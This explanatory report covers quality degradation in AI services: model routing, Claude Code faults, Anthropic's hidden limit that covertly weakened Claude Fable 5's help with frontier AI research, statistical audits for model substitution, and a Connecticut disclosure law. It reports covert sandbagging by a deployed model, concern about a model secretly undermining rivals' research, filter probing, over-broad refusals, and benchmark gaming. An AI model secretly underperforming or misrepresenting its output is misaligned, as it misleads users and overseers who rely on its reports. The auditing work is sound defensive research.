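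OpenAI admitted it had not announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle, and promised to announce even subtle changes in future. Customer ratings are a poor safeguard here because people may enjoy flattering answers and rate them highly even when the advice is bad.

GPT-5 arrived that August with a system that chose a model for each question. Particle.news' *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5 Faults and Restores GPT-4 Access as Enterprise Demand Soars* reports that a fault in this system sent some questions to weaker models. OpenAI apologised. In September, OpenAI switched models intentionally. According to lex-au's hostile but detailed *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, users worked out on 27 September that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to a model they had not selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed it the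 next day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said OpenAI was testing message-by-message switching for "sensitive and emotional topics".

On 2 September, OpenAI had described in general terms a system for switching models, but, as The Decoder noted, it was for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category. ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models, although it would name the active model if asked. Subscribers could not turn the switching off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". The replacement was sometimes a model that reasons for longer, so the answers were not necessarily worse, but they did not come from the model the subscriber had picked. OpenAI also had a serious reason for the switch: to protect people in distress.

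OpenAI handled the complaints about Codex more openly. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation by Thibault Sottiaux's Codex team, which found several problems but no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Codex also lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and a fault that made it switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Customers had also begun connecting more external tools to Codex, and OpenAI's tests suggested that simpler setups worked better, so some of the decline may have come from how people were using it.

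In February 2026, a paying Codex user noticed that the service had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex (forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). The likely cause was a fallback for suspicious cybersecurity requests that had also caught some legitimate work. By the end of April, Codex displayed a notice when it used this fallback (Vaughan, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, 2026). Legitimate requests can still be flagged by mistake, but users no longer have to search the logs to find out.

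Sottiaux acknowledged another drop in quality in May, this time after about 48 hours. He wrote on X that his team had fixed two problems affecting GPT-5.5 in Codex and would reset usage limits. OpenAI admitted the drop much faster than Anthropic had in April, but it published no explanation of what the problems were, according to Editor J (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

The latest complaints have the least support. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (快科技, September 2026), a Chinese report, described users who believed that OpenAI was sending their GPT-6 Astra requests to weaker models, with Chinese-language users worst affected. Some said that a new version of the app had helped. The report includes no records showing which model answered. It links to a page for identifying the model from the "random" numbers it produces, an example of the statistical tests that outsiders have developed.

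Editor J also mentions suspicions that Google deliberately weakened Gemini 3.1, but gives no evidence for them. The lack of a confirmed case doesn't show that Gemini has been more reliable. Outsiders know the causes of most faults at Anthropic and OpenAI only because those companies chose to publish them.

### Why a fault looks like throttling

AI companies have a motive to serve worse answers. Longer reasoning uses more computing power, which has been scarce, and a customer on a fixed monthly subscription pays the same either way. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) blamed insufficient capacity for almost an hour and a half of errors and slow responses in January 2026. In April the company told *Fortune* that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

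On 26 March 2026 Anthropic announced that customers would reach their usage limits sooner on weekday mornings, Pacific time, because of growing demand. On the same day it introduced the memory fault, which made Claude forgetful and used up allowances faster. A customer who knew about the new limits and then noticed worse answers had good reason to connect the two.

Several of the faults began with attempts to save computing power or time. The memory fault came from an efficiency measure, and the fault that discarded likely words came from a faster approximation. The lower reasoning effort was a choice to use less computing per task. Users may therefore have been right that pressure on capacity was hurting quality, even if nobody at Anthropic had decided to give them worse answers. A company that is short of computers will look for more shortcuts, and each one can introduce new mistakes.

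Customers wanted to know why Claude Code was worse, but Anthropic's employees answered that they had not degraded the model. Nolan reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong, then defended some changes as beneficial to users, and admitted the faults only on 23 April. Comcast's explanations had also shifted as evidence built up. But Comcast knew that it was forging packets, whereas nothing published so far shows that Anthropic knew about the memory fault when it issued its first denials. In April, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim became harder to defend in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a deliberate hidden limit.

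### Cancellations and lost trust

Several Claude Code customers said publicly that they had cancelled, and others complained that Anthropic had "gaslit" them. No one has published a count of cancellations. However, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion in early April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the web-traffic firm Similarweb reported rapid growth in users during March.

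These figures are weak evidence of how trust changed. They predate Anthropic's admission, and many new customers had come to Claude because of the company's unrelated dispute with the US Department of Defense. Their arrival can easily hide the departure of a few thousand experienced programmers. A survey that followed the same customers from February to May would have been far more useful, but nobody appears to have run one.

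OpenAI's investigation of Codex came closer to measuring how customers respond to lower quality. Tibo and the team modelled how hardware, software version and time of day related to whether people kept using Codex from hour to hour. The results partly supported their finding that the older hardware performed worse. Codex's main business figures had shown no immediate sign of trouble, so some customers may have been leaving because of poor answers, but too few to affect the totals. The analysis measures dissatisfaction more than distrust, because users could not know which hardware had served them.

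Some customers remained sceptical after Anthropic published its postmortem. One told the company on X that they appreciated it but did not believe Anthropic had fixed everything. In the Uber experiment, apologies backfired when Uber promised to do better and then failed again, which suggests why a second explanation may persuade fewer people than the first. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests in September 2025, and seven months later it explained why its tests had missed three more problems.

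## Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research requests in 2026

On 9 June 2026, about seven weeks after explaining the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had released publicly. The 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced language models, without any sign to users. Researchers objected within hours, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible one.

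### What the system card disclosed

Fable 5 came with four new restrictions, three of them visible to users. When Anthropic's software detected a request that was about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or apparently meant for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

The fourth restriction covered the development of "frontier" (most advanced) language models. Anthropic's examples included spreading a model's training over many computers and designing AI chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic altered the request or adjusted the model to make the help less effective. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the original passage, which the blogger thezvi reproduces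 in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

A few customers could have run into the limit often, even though those figures are small. If 0.1 per cent of organisations sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic and received all of the weakened answers, the limit would have applied to 30 per cent of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models are likely to send more requests than the average customer.

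Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the hidden limit switched people to a less capable model, but the system card had ruled this out. The difference affects whether users could have detected the limit from logs. A Codex user had discovered OpenAI's substitution in February by reading detailed logs, but a log of Fable 5's answers would presumably have shown, correctly, that they came from Fable 5.

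### Whether a published limit can be secret

A Hacker News commenter quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted the *System Card* there. Ready published his complaint the same day.

Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy without telling customers when it was applied to them. The disclosure was still much better than Comcast's vague reference to "rate limitations", because it named the subjects covered, estimated how many customers the limit would affect and admitted that they would not be notified. Anthropic also published it before anyone caught the company, whereas Apple, Comcast and Volkswagen explained themselves only after outsiders found evidence.

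But few customers read a 319-page technical report, and the launch announcement gave them no reason to look. Anthropic described the three visible restrictions there and promised to tell users whenever one applied. It also said that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no other model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for approved organisations. The hidden limit didn't involve another model either, so a customer affected by it would have assumed Fable 5 was working at full strength.

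### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic feared that Claude would speed up the work of other developers whose systems pose similar risks but who take fewer precautions. It had raised this concern in a February risk report, though in its revised *System Card* (2026) it says it is still uncertain how severe the danger is. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it most wanted to stop were the most willing to break that rule.

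After the criticism began, Anthropic added a national-security argument. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and that it did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

Neither argument explains why the limit had to be invisible. Anthropic gave its reason only when it abandoned the idea, in a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible limit, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. It said an invisible limit could be narrower, catch fewer harmless requests and be ready sooner.

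Suppose Anthropic wants to stop a certain company, and an engineer there asks for help with a training system. The engineer sees a notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over, then keeps removing suspicious phrases and trying again until the notice disappears. Each attempt reveals a little more about what the filter blocks. To withstand this, Anthropic must also block many requests that merely resemble the dangerous ones. Without a notice, the engineer has to guess from the quality of the answer whether the limit is on, which is slower and less reliable.

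The argument is sound but incomplete, and users did start experimenting with the visible filters. thezvi quotes one user who said, possibly as a joke, that Fable 5 would help with research into how models work if he kept adding "for safety reasons" and never wrote "improve".

The visible limits also blocked a lot of harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. Anthropic had deliberately made that filter broad to release the model quickly, so the reduction reflects its initial caution more than the limit's visibility. Still, the company was able to greatly narrow a visible limit within two months.

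### Honesty, competition and unreliable research

Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, published one of the most detailed objections in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post on his blog Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product and found the visible limits consistent, if frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI", and worried that a future model might secretly interfere with a workplace it considered unsafe.

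Lambert also asked why AI research had no visible filter when the other subjects did. He thought the inconsistency suggested that Anthropic was using safety to protect its lead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

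Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. He proposed instead that the leading company should not use its top model for such work, but that others should be free to. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to overtake Anthropic and advance the frontier itself. His argument that Anthropic's policy would widen its advantage was stronger, and making the limit visible did not address it.

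The hidden limit could also have affected people who were not competing with Anthropic. Ready runs a small travel website and trains his own models to rank its results. One model he adapts, CLIP, was a frontier research project five years earlier, so he doubted that anyone could clearly separate frontier research from ordinary product development. The risk is greater for scientists, because errors can end up in published results. A researcher comparing two training methods might reject the better one because Claude had given deliberately poor help with it.

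Making a model worse at one task without causing other problems was also hard. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures, along with what looked like distress in the model. The version released in June did not increase those signs of distress, so Anthropic had apparently fixed the worst of the problem. Anthropic expected the limit to have little effect on anything else, but customers had no way to check this.

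The system card describes a risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies on its own initiative. thezvi noticed the tension between that concern and the new limit. A decision by Anthropic's staff is easier to control than a model acting alone, but an engineer at another company who received bad advice could not have told which was the cause.

thezvi defended Anthropic's right to withhold help from competitors and pointed out that every AI company suppresses some kinds of output without telling users. Much of this happens in training, however, and applies to everyone. If it makes a model worse at programming, published test scores should show it. A limit that applies only to selected requests can leave those scores intact, much as Samsung's phones slowed games and spared benchmark apps.

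### The apology and the visible replacement

On 10 June Anthropic told journalists it would make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, repeating the phrase the company had used in April about reducing Claude Code's reasoning effort. Anthropic apologised and warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the filter.

| | Original limit | Replacement |
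|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Fable 5, made less effective | Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps; no answer by default through the API |
| What the user saw | Nothing unusual | A notice in the apps, or a reason for the refusal through the API |
| Main risk for harmless work | Bad advice that looks normal | An unnecessary refusal or a weaker model |

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In a list of changes at the front, it acknowledged that an earlier edition had described a different safeguard, and elsewhere in the card it kept a short account of how the earlier safeguard had affected the model. But the rewritten section on safeguards omits both the 0.03 per cent estimate and the statement that the limit would be invisible (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who wants the original wording has to find an old copy or one of the many posts that quoted it.

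Anthropic has kept the visible limit. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, covers both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The page lists a narrow range of frontier development tasks, including writing low-level software for certain non-standard chips, which fits the national-security argument. When the filter blocks a request, the app displays a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models.

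Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, gives such refusals their own category, "frontier_llm". The documentation also covers Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but Anthropic sets the safeguards separately for each model, so they need not all block the same requests. It explains the category by referring to competing AI models and Anthropic's commercial terms, without mentioning safety. That gives some support to Lambert's suspicion about competition, though a company can be motivated by both competition and safety.

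Anthropic also charges for requests refused in this category, even if the model has written nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. This is a better response to probing than secrecy, because each test of the filter costs money and honest users still learn what happened. However, users whose harmless requests trigger the filter also have to pay. As of September, Anthropic charged for refusals in only three categories, which it said had the fewest false alarms. If so, the visible limit on AI development had become fairly precise within three months.

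Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, opens by describing Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It doesn't mention the limit on AI development there, but the June announcement left the limit out too, so the omission is not evidence that Anthropic has dropped it.

### How much trust the reversal restored

Critics of the hidden limit had mixed reactions to the change. In an update to his post, Lambert praised Anthropic's speed but wrote that the change "does not fully address the trust that has been broken" (Interconnects). Willison was pleased about the visibility but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing such requests altogether. According to thezvi, who considered the matter mostly settled, Ball still thought that Anthropic should have known better but gave it credit for correcting the mistake quickly. These few prominent and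 unusually well-informed users may not represent customers in general.

Suspicion spread well beyond the people the limit was meant to affect. Many X users insisted that the true share of weakened requests was much higher than 0.03 per cent. They had no evidence, but Anthropic had designed the limit so that nobody outside the company could check. thezvi argued that a visible limit affecting ten times as many requests would have done less damage than a hidden one that made people wonder about every odd answer. His numbers were only illustrations, but his reasoning explains how a limit designed to disturb as few people as possible could alarm so many.

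Usage figures cannot show whether customers left over the hidden limit. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive and restored it on 1 July, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The suspension came only three days after the launch, and Anthropic changed the policy during those three days. The company had also begun requiring 30-day retention of business customers' Fable 5 data, which gave some of them a separate reason to stay away.

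Anthropic corrected itself far faster than Apple, which took more than a year to start notifying owners of slowed phones. It could do so partly because critics could quote Anthropic's own description instead of spending months proving that a limit existed. Other companies may unfortunately conclude that disclosing less is safer, since outsiders might never have noticed a limit that affected three requests in 10,000.

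Goldman reminded readers that the apology came after the complaints about Claude Code. Unlike Uber's coupons, Anthropic's remedy had a downside for customers, because it caused more false alarms. But customers now see a notice whenever another model takes over. An answer without a notice still looks the same as one weakened by the original limit, so customers have to take Anthropic's word that the hidden version is gone.

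## How outsiders can test whether an AI service has been degraded

Customers who suspect that an AI service has got worse usually have only examples of bad answers to point to. Statistical tests provide much better evidence, and since 2024 researchers have used them to catch companies serving something different from the model they advertised. The tests work best on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. They are weaker on closed services such as Claude and ChatGPT, which drew most of the complaints described earlier.

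### Why a run of bad answers proves little

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can succeed one day and fail the next. Suppose a programmer gives a model ten tasks a day and it completes 80 per cent of them on average. On about one day in thirty, it will fail at least half of them even though the model hasn't changed. If 100,000 people use the model like this, more than 3,000 will have such a day on any given date, and a few hundred angry posts can look like evidence of a widespread problem.

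Users' work and expectations also change. A programming project grows, so later requests are harder than earlier ones. People give a model more ambitious work as they come to rely on it, and they stop being impressed by answers that delighted them in the first week. Detailed records like Laurenzo's analysis of her Claude Code sessions are far better than memory, but they don't control for the difficulty of the work. Testers can control for it with a fixed set of tasks.

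### How many tasks a fair comparison needs

Suppose a model's success rate has fallen from 80 to 77 per cent. A tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the old and new versions attempt separate sets of independent tasks, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,940 tasks

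The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The term in square brackets is how much results vary by chance. Because the size of the fall is squared, detecting a small fall takes a very large sample.

| Fall in success rate | Tasks needed for each version |
|---|---|
| From 80 to 60 per cent | About 80 |
| From 80 to 70 per cent | About 290 |
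| From 80 to 77 per cent | About 2,940 |
| From 80 to 79 per cent | About 25,600 |

A tester who runs only 30 tasks on each version could reliably detect a drop in the success rate from 80 to about 47 per cent, but not a smaller one. BridgeMind had run no more than 30 tasks per version when it announced a steep decline in Claude.

Giving both versions the same tasks can make the test much cheaper. Most tasks are easy enough for both versions or too hard for both, so the evidence comes from the tasks on which they differ. Suppose that on 5 per cent of tasks the old version succeeds and the new one fails, and on 2 per cent the reverse happens. The net fall is still three percentage points, but the tester now needs only

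n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²] ÷ 0.03² ≈ 600 tasks

This reduction depends on the two versions agreeing on most tasks. If their results on the same task were unrelated, they would differ on about 34 per cent of tasks, and the formula would give 2,940 again. Testers also have to plan ahead, because they can't run new tasks on an old version once the company has replaced it.

Testers also have to keep the rest of the set-up fixed. The research group Epoch AI varied the wording of its instructions and the randomness setting for an OpenAI model on a 198-question science test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but the test was too small for these differences to be statistically significant. On a programming benchmark, changing the software that operates the model changed the score by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per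 cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model.

### Comparing the answers themselves

A success rate records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two versions of a model can have the same success rate but tend to use different words, so a test that compares the text itself can detect a change with far fewer requests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed the test on which much of the later work builds. The main successors are the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and the method in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026).

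All three tests need only text from the service, but the tester must also have a trusted copy of the model to compare it with.

| Test | Typical requests to the service | Work on the trusted copy | Sign of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 25 prompts, ten times each | Answer the same prompts ten times each | Answers from the two sources match less than answers from one source do |
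| Zhu and colleagues | 100 ordinary questions, once each | Answer each question 100 times and score every answer | The service's scores are not spread evenly among the trusted copy's |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 ordinary questions, once each | Score the service's answers, after practice runs under many settings | Too many answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write |

#### Model equality testing

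In the test by Gao and colleagues, each prompt is a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia for the model to continue. The tester compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. The statistic is, apart from scaling,

D = (average matches within the trusted copy's answers) + (average matches within the service's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

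Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the sources look identical. If they match at only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether chance could explain a D of 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often D is at least 6.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models that a host had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise numbers to save money). It was poor at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It always detected when a host substituted an unrelated model, but it caught some swaps between models in Llama, Meta's open-weight family, only about three-quarters of the time.

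The test can show that a customer is not getting the advertised model, but a separate test of quality is needed to tell whether the customer is worse off. Gao and colleagues found that D was only moderately related to scores on a programming benchmark.

#### The rank-based test

Zhu and colleagues score each answer by how well the trusted copy predicts it. At every word, the trusted copy ranks all possible next words from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's words. The tester then checks where the service's score falls among the scores of 100 answers the trusted copy gave to the same question. If the service runs the same model, its score should be equally likely to land at any position among them. If too many of the service's scores fall near one end, the model is probably different.

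The researchers simulated a host that diverts some requests to a cheaper version of a model, and averaged the results over every possible share of diverted requests. Their test detected versions quantized to 4 bits in 39 to 64 per cent of trials, compared with 21 to 63 per cent for the test by Gao and colleagues. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions, but both easily detected hidden instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules.

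An experiment on real hosts showed one advantage of the rank-based test. One host, Hugging Face, was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position and caused the older test to flag the service in every trial. When the researchers restored the space, the older test flagged the service in only 21 per cent of trials, close to the rank-based test's 19 per cent.

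#### API-TAIL and honest variation

The missing space is one example of how honest hosts run the same model with different settings, often without documenting them. Hosts choose a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, and may add penalties for repetition or a default system prompt. These choices change the text, so a test that compares a host with one "correct" set-up may wrongly flag an honest company's service as degraded.

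Mei and colleagues measure how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. They then choose the one temperature that makes the whole batch look as typical as possible. Legitimate settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this removes most of their effect. They count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. They use practice runs under 16 to 19 legitimate settings to decide how many such answers they allow, which was between five and eight out of 200 in the main experiments.

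In trials on 26 apparently honest services, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a host diverted 10 per cent of requests to a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the practice runs, the test wrongly flagged one model developer's own service in 27 per cent of audits, so its accuracy depends on the tester including every legitimate setting in those runs.

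The API-TAIL test performed worst against a plausible way to cheat, in which a developer substitutes the previous release of the same model on its own platform. The test detected this substitution in at most 7 per cent of audits using long answers, even when a quarter of the requests went to the older model. Heavily quantized services also passed the test when the answers were short.

Under the same tolerance for honest settings, Gao's and Zhu's tests detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions in the main comparison. Mei and colleagues chose the conditions and had to adapt both tests, so this result doesn't mean the tests are useless. But it suggests that testers who want to avoid false accusations may miss much of the cheating.

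### What audits of commercial hosts have found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven services, including all of Perplexity's, differed from the files Meta had published. Some were further from the real model than a different model would have been. Only Fireworks AI and Together.ai disclosed changes that could affect the output. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai, whose services all passed, but the team declared this and showed no company the results before publication.

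Some discrepancies turned out to be mistakes. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on eleven hosts, using competition mathematics problems. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the median score was 93.3 per cent at six of them, 80 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 per cent at CompactifAI, which specialises in compressed models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored requests for high reasoning effort and used the medium setting instead. Microsoft fixed the fault, and by 20 August Azure's score had risen to 93.3 per cent.

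Epoch AI found a similar fault at Amazon Bedrock, where the same model performed equally well at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. Other hosts cut answers off before the advertised maximum length. Epoch AI concluded that the choice of host affected a model's score more than any other factor it examined, and that hosts made more mistakes with newly released models.

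Developers of open-weight models have a commercial reason to care how other companies run them, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and other companies'. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the early complaints to wrong settings, and Moonshot released a set of checks that anyone can run. An engineer trying to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM, a popular program for running models, also got very different ones at first (vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*). A large discrepancy is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, since this engineer was trying to match the official service.

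The evidence is stronger against some gateways, which resell access to many companies' models through a single account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained software to recognise models by their answers to 55 questions, then tested ten gateways. The software recognised 97 per cent of answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13 to 97 per cent, and it was below 75 per cent for four of them. One gateway also charged 63 per cent more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

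In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", which sell unofficial access to models in countries where the developers do not offer them. Eleven of the 24 model services they tested failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through the three resellers. The researchers also found 187 academic papers that had used shadow APIs, so some published findings about a named model may describe a different one. They do not claim that the operators acted deliberately, because a statistical match is evidence of substitution, but not proof.

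### Closed models and comparisons with the past

Lin, Zhang and their colleagues could test resellers of closed models by using the official service as the reference. A customer who suspects the official service itself has no such reference, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the files for their main models. In practice, the customer can instead compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

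The cheapest test is to send a single letter, "x", and ask for one word (or piece of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest replies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did this every hour for more than four months on 189 services in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the computers process several customers' requests together, so the researchers looked for changes in the averages. Fourteen services at Fireworks showed nine likely changes in total, or about two a year for each service.

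At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. But only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, reveal the probabilities the checks rely on.

For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two possible next words are almost exactly tied. With randomness turned down as far as possible, a model nearly always gives the same reply to a prompt, but on these it alternates. If a model answers such a prompt with "red" and "blue" about equally often in June, but only with "red" in July, even a tiny change to the model could have broken the tie. The researchers tried the method on 131 services and found suitable prompts for most of them.

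Because this monitoring is so sensitive, a safety update, a new type of chip or a cheaper model could each set off an alarm. The alarm doesn't show what changed, or whether the answers got better or worse. To find out whether quality fell, a tester still has to run a large set of tasks and compare the results with ones from before the change. Monitoring the API would also have missed the Claude Code faults of March and April 2026, which were in the programming tool.

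Rare or selective limits are the hardest to find. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 0.03 per cent, a tester who sent 200 typical requests to Fable 5 would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of triggering its hidden limit, and one weak answer would not have proved anything. Asking only about frontier AI development would have worked better, but the tester would still have needed to know how well Fable 5 answered those questions without the limit.

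### Services that recognise a test

A provider could also cheat by recognising test questions and sending them to the full model. Repeating one Wikipedia fragment ten times looks unusual, and sending the letter "x" every hour looks even more so. Zhu and colleagues reduced this risk by asking each question only once and taking them from real conversations, much as Wehe replays real video traffic to test internet providers. They say they have not tried their test against a provider that knows how it works.

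Customers could go further by saving a sample of their own work and scoring the answers later, which is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on public roads. None of these audits caught a provider treating test questions better than ordinary ones, but the results would look the same if a provider had done so undetected.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the nearest AI parallel to a specially prepared test car, although no software had to recognise a test. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Maverick second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score came from an "experimental chat version", which developers could not download. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Meta admitted that month that the two versions differed.

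Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions and that this one was optimised for conversation. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena updated its policies to make its rankings fairer and easier to reproduce, and added the version that developers could download, which ranked 32nd.

Meta had disclosed the special version, but a developer who looked only at the ranking would have expected a much more popular model than the one available. This was a misleading test result rather than throttling, because nobody's existing service got worse. It was fairly easy to expose because Meta had published the ordinary model, so anyone could compare the two. If a company submitted a special version of a closed model, outsiders could compare the ranked model's answers with those from the paid service, but they would find it much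 harder to tell a deliberate substitution from different settings or a later update.

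## What the law requires companies to say about AI output quality

Outsiders can rarely prove that a closed AI service has got worse, so its customers depend on what the law makes the company tell them. Connecticut has a new rule for AI subscriptions. In the rest of the United States, customers rely mainly on general bans on deception. The European Union has a consumer law, older than ChatGPT, on changes to digital services.

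### Connecticut's rule for AI subscriptions

On 27 May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Its first section would have required companies to disclose the limitations of an AI subscription before charging for it, but that section never took effect. Six days later, the governor signed Public Act 26-100 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). It replaced that section with a narrower rule, described in the legislative research office's bill analysis (OLR, 2026).

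| | Original section | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Anyone selling an AI product by subscription | Makers of generative AI systems with more than a million users a month |
| Customers protected | All Connecticut residents | Residents using the service personally, not for work |
| Products | Anything that uses AI | Technology that generates images, audio or video |
| Start date | 1 October 2026, but repealed before then | 1 October 2026 |

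The replacement's list of products leaves out text. ChatGPT makes pictures and speech, so the rule probably covers it, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a service that mostly writes, such as Claude. Legislators evidently had chatbots in mind, because the law mentions limits on tokens, the pieces of words companies use to measure text. A company could still argue that the definition excludes text services because it doesn't list text.

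Neither version defines "limitation". Both require the company to disclose any "quantitative or qualitative limitations" it may impose, including those it imposes in response to the customer's actions. A cap of 100 images a month would be quantitative, and a policy of sending long conversations to a weaker model would presumably be qualitative. The company must also disclose whether it can reduce the quantity or quality of any feature at its discretion. *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions*, published on Inside Privacy by the law firm Covington, calls this the first AI-specific subscription law that the firm had seen.

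The law is much weaker on what happens after the sale. Suppose Priya, who lives in Hartford, has a subscription that renews on the first of each month. When she signed up, the company told her that it might reduce the quality of any feature, and she accepted. On 10 November, the company halves the amount of reasoning behind each answer. It doesn't have to tell her that day. The renewal notice on 1 December must list limitations that will start or change with the new month, but this one started in November and continues unchanged. Read literally, the law may never require the company to mention it.

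The rule on the company's discretion is similarly unclear. OLR says a renewal notice must cover discretion that the company will exercise for the first time in the new term. Inside Privacy says the notice must cover discretion that the company will be *able* to exercise for the first time, which matches the wording of the original act. On the second reading, a company that reserved the right at the start can use it later without a new notice.

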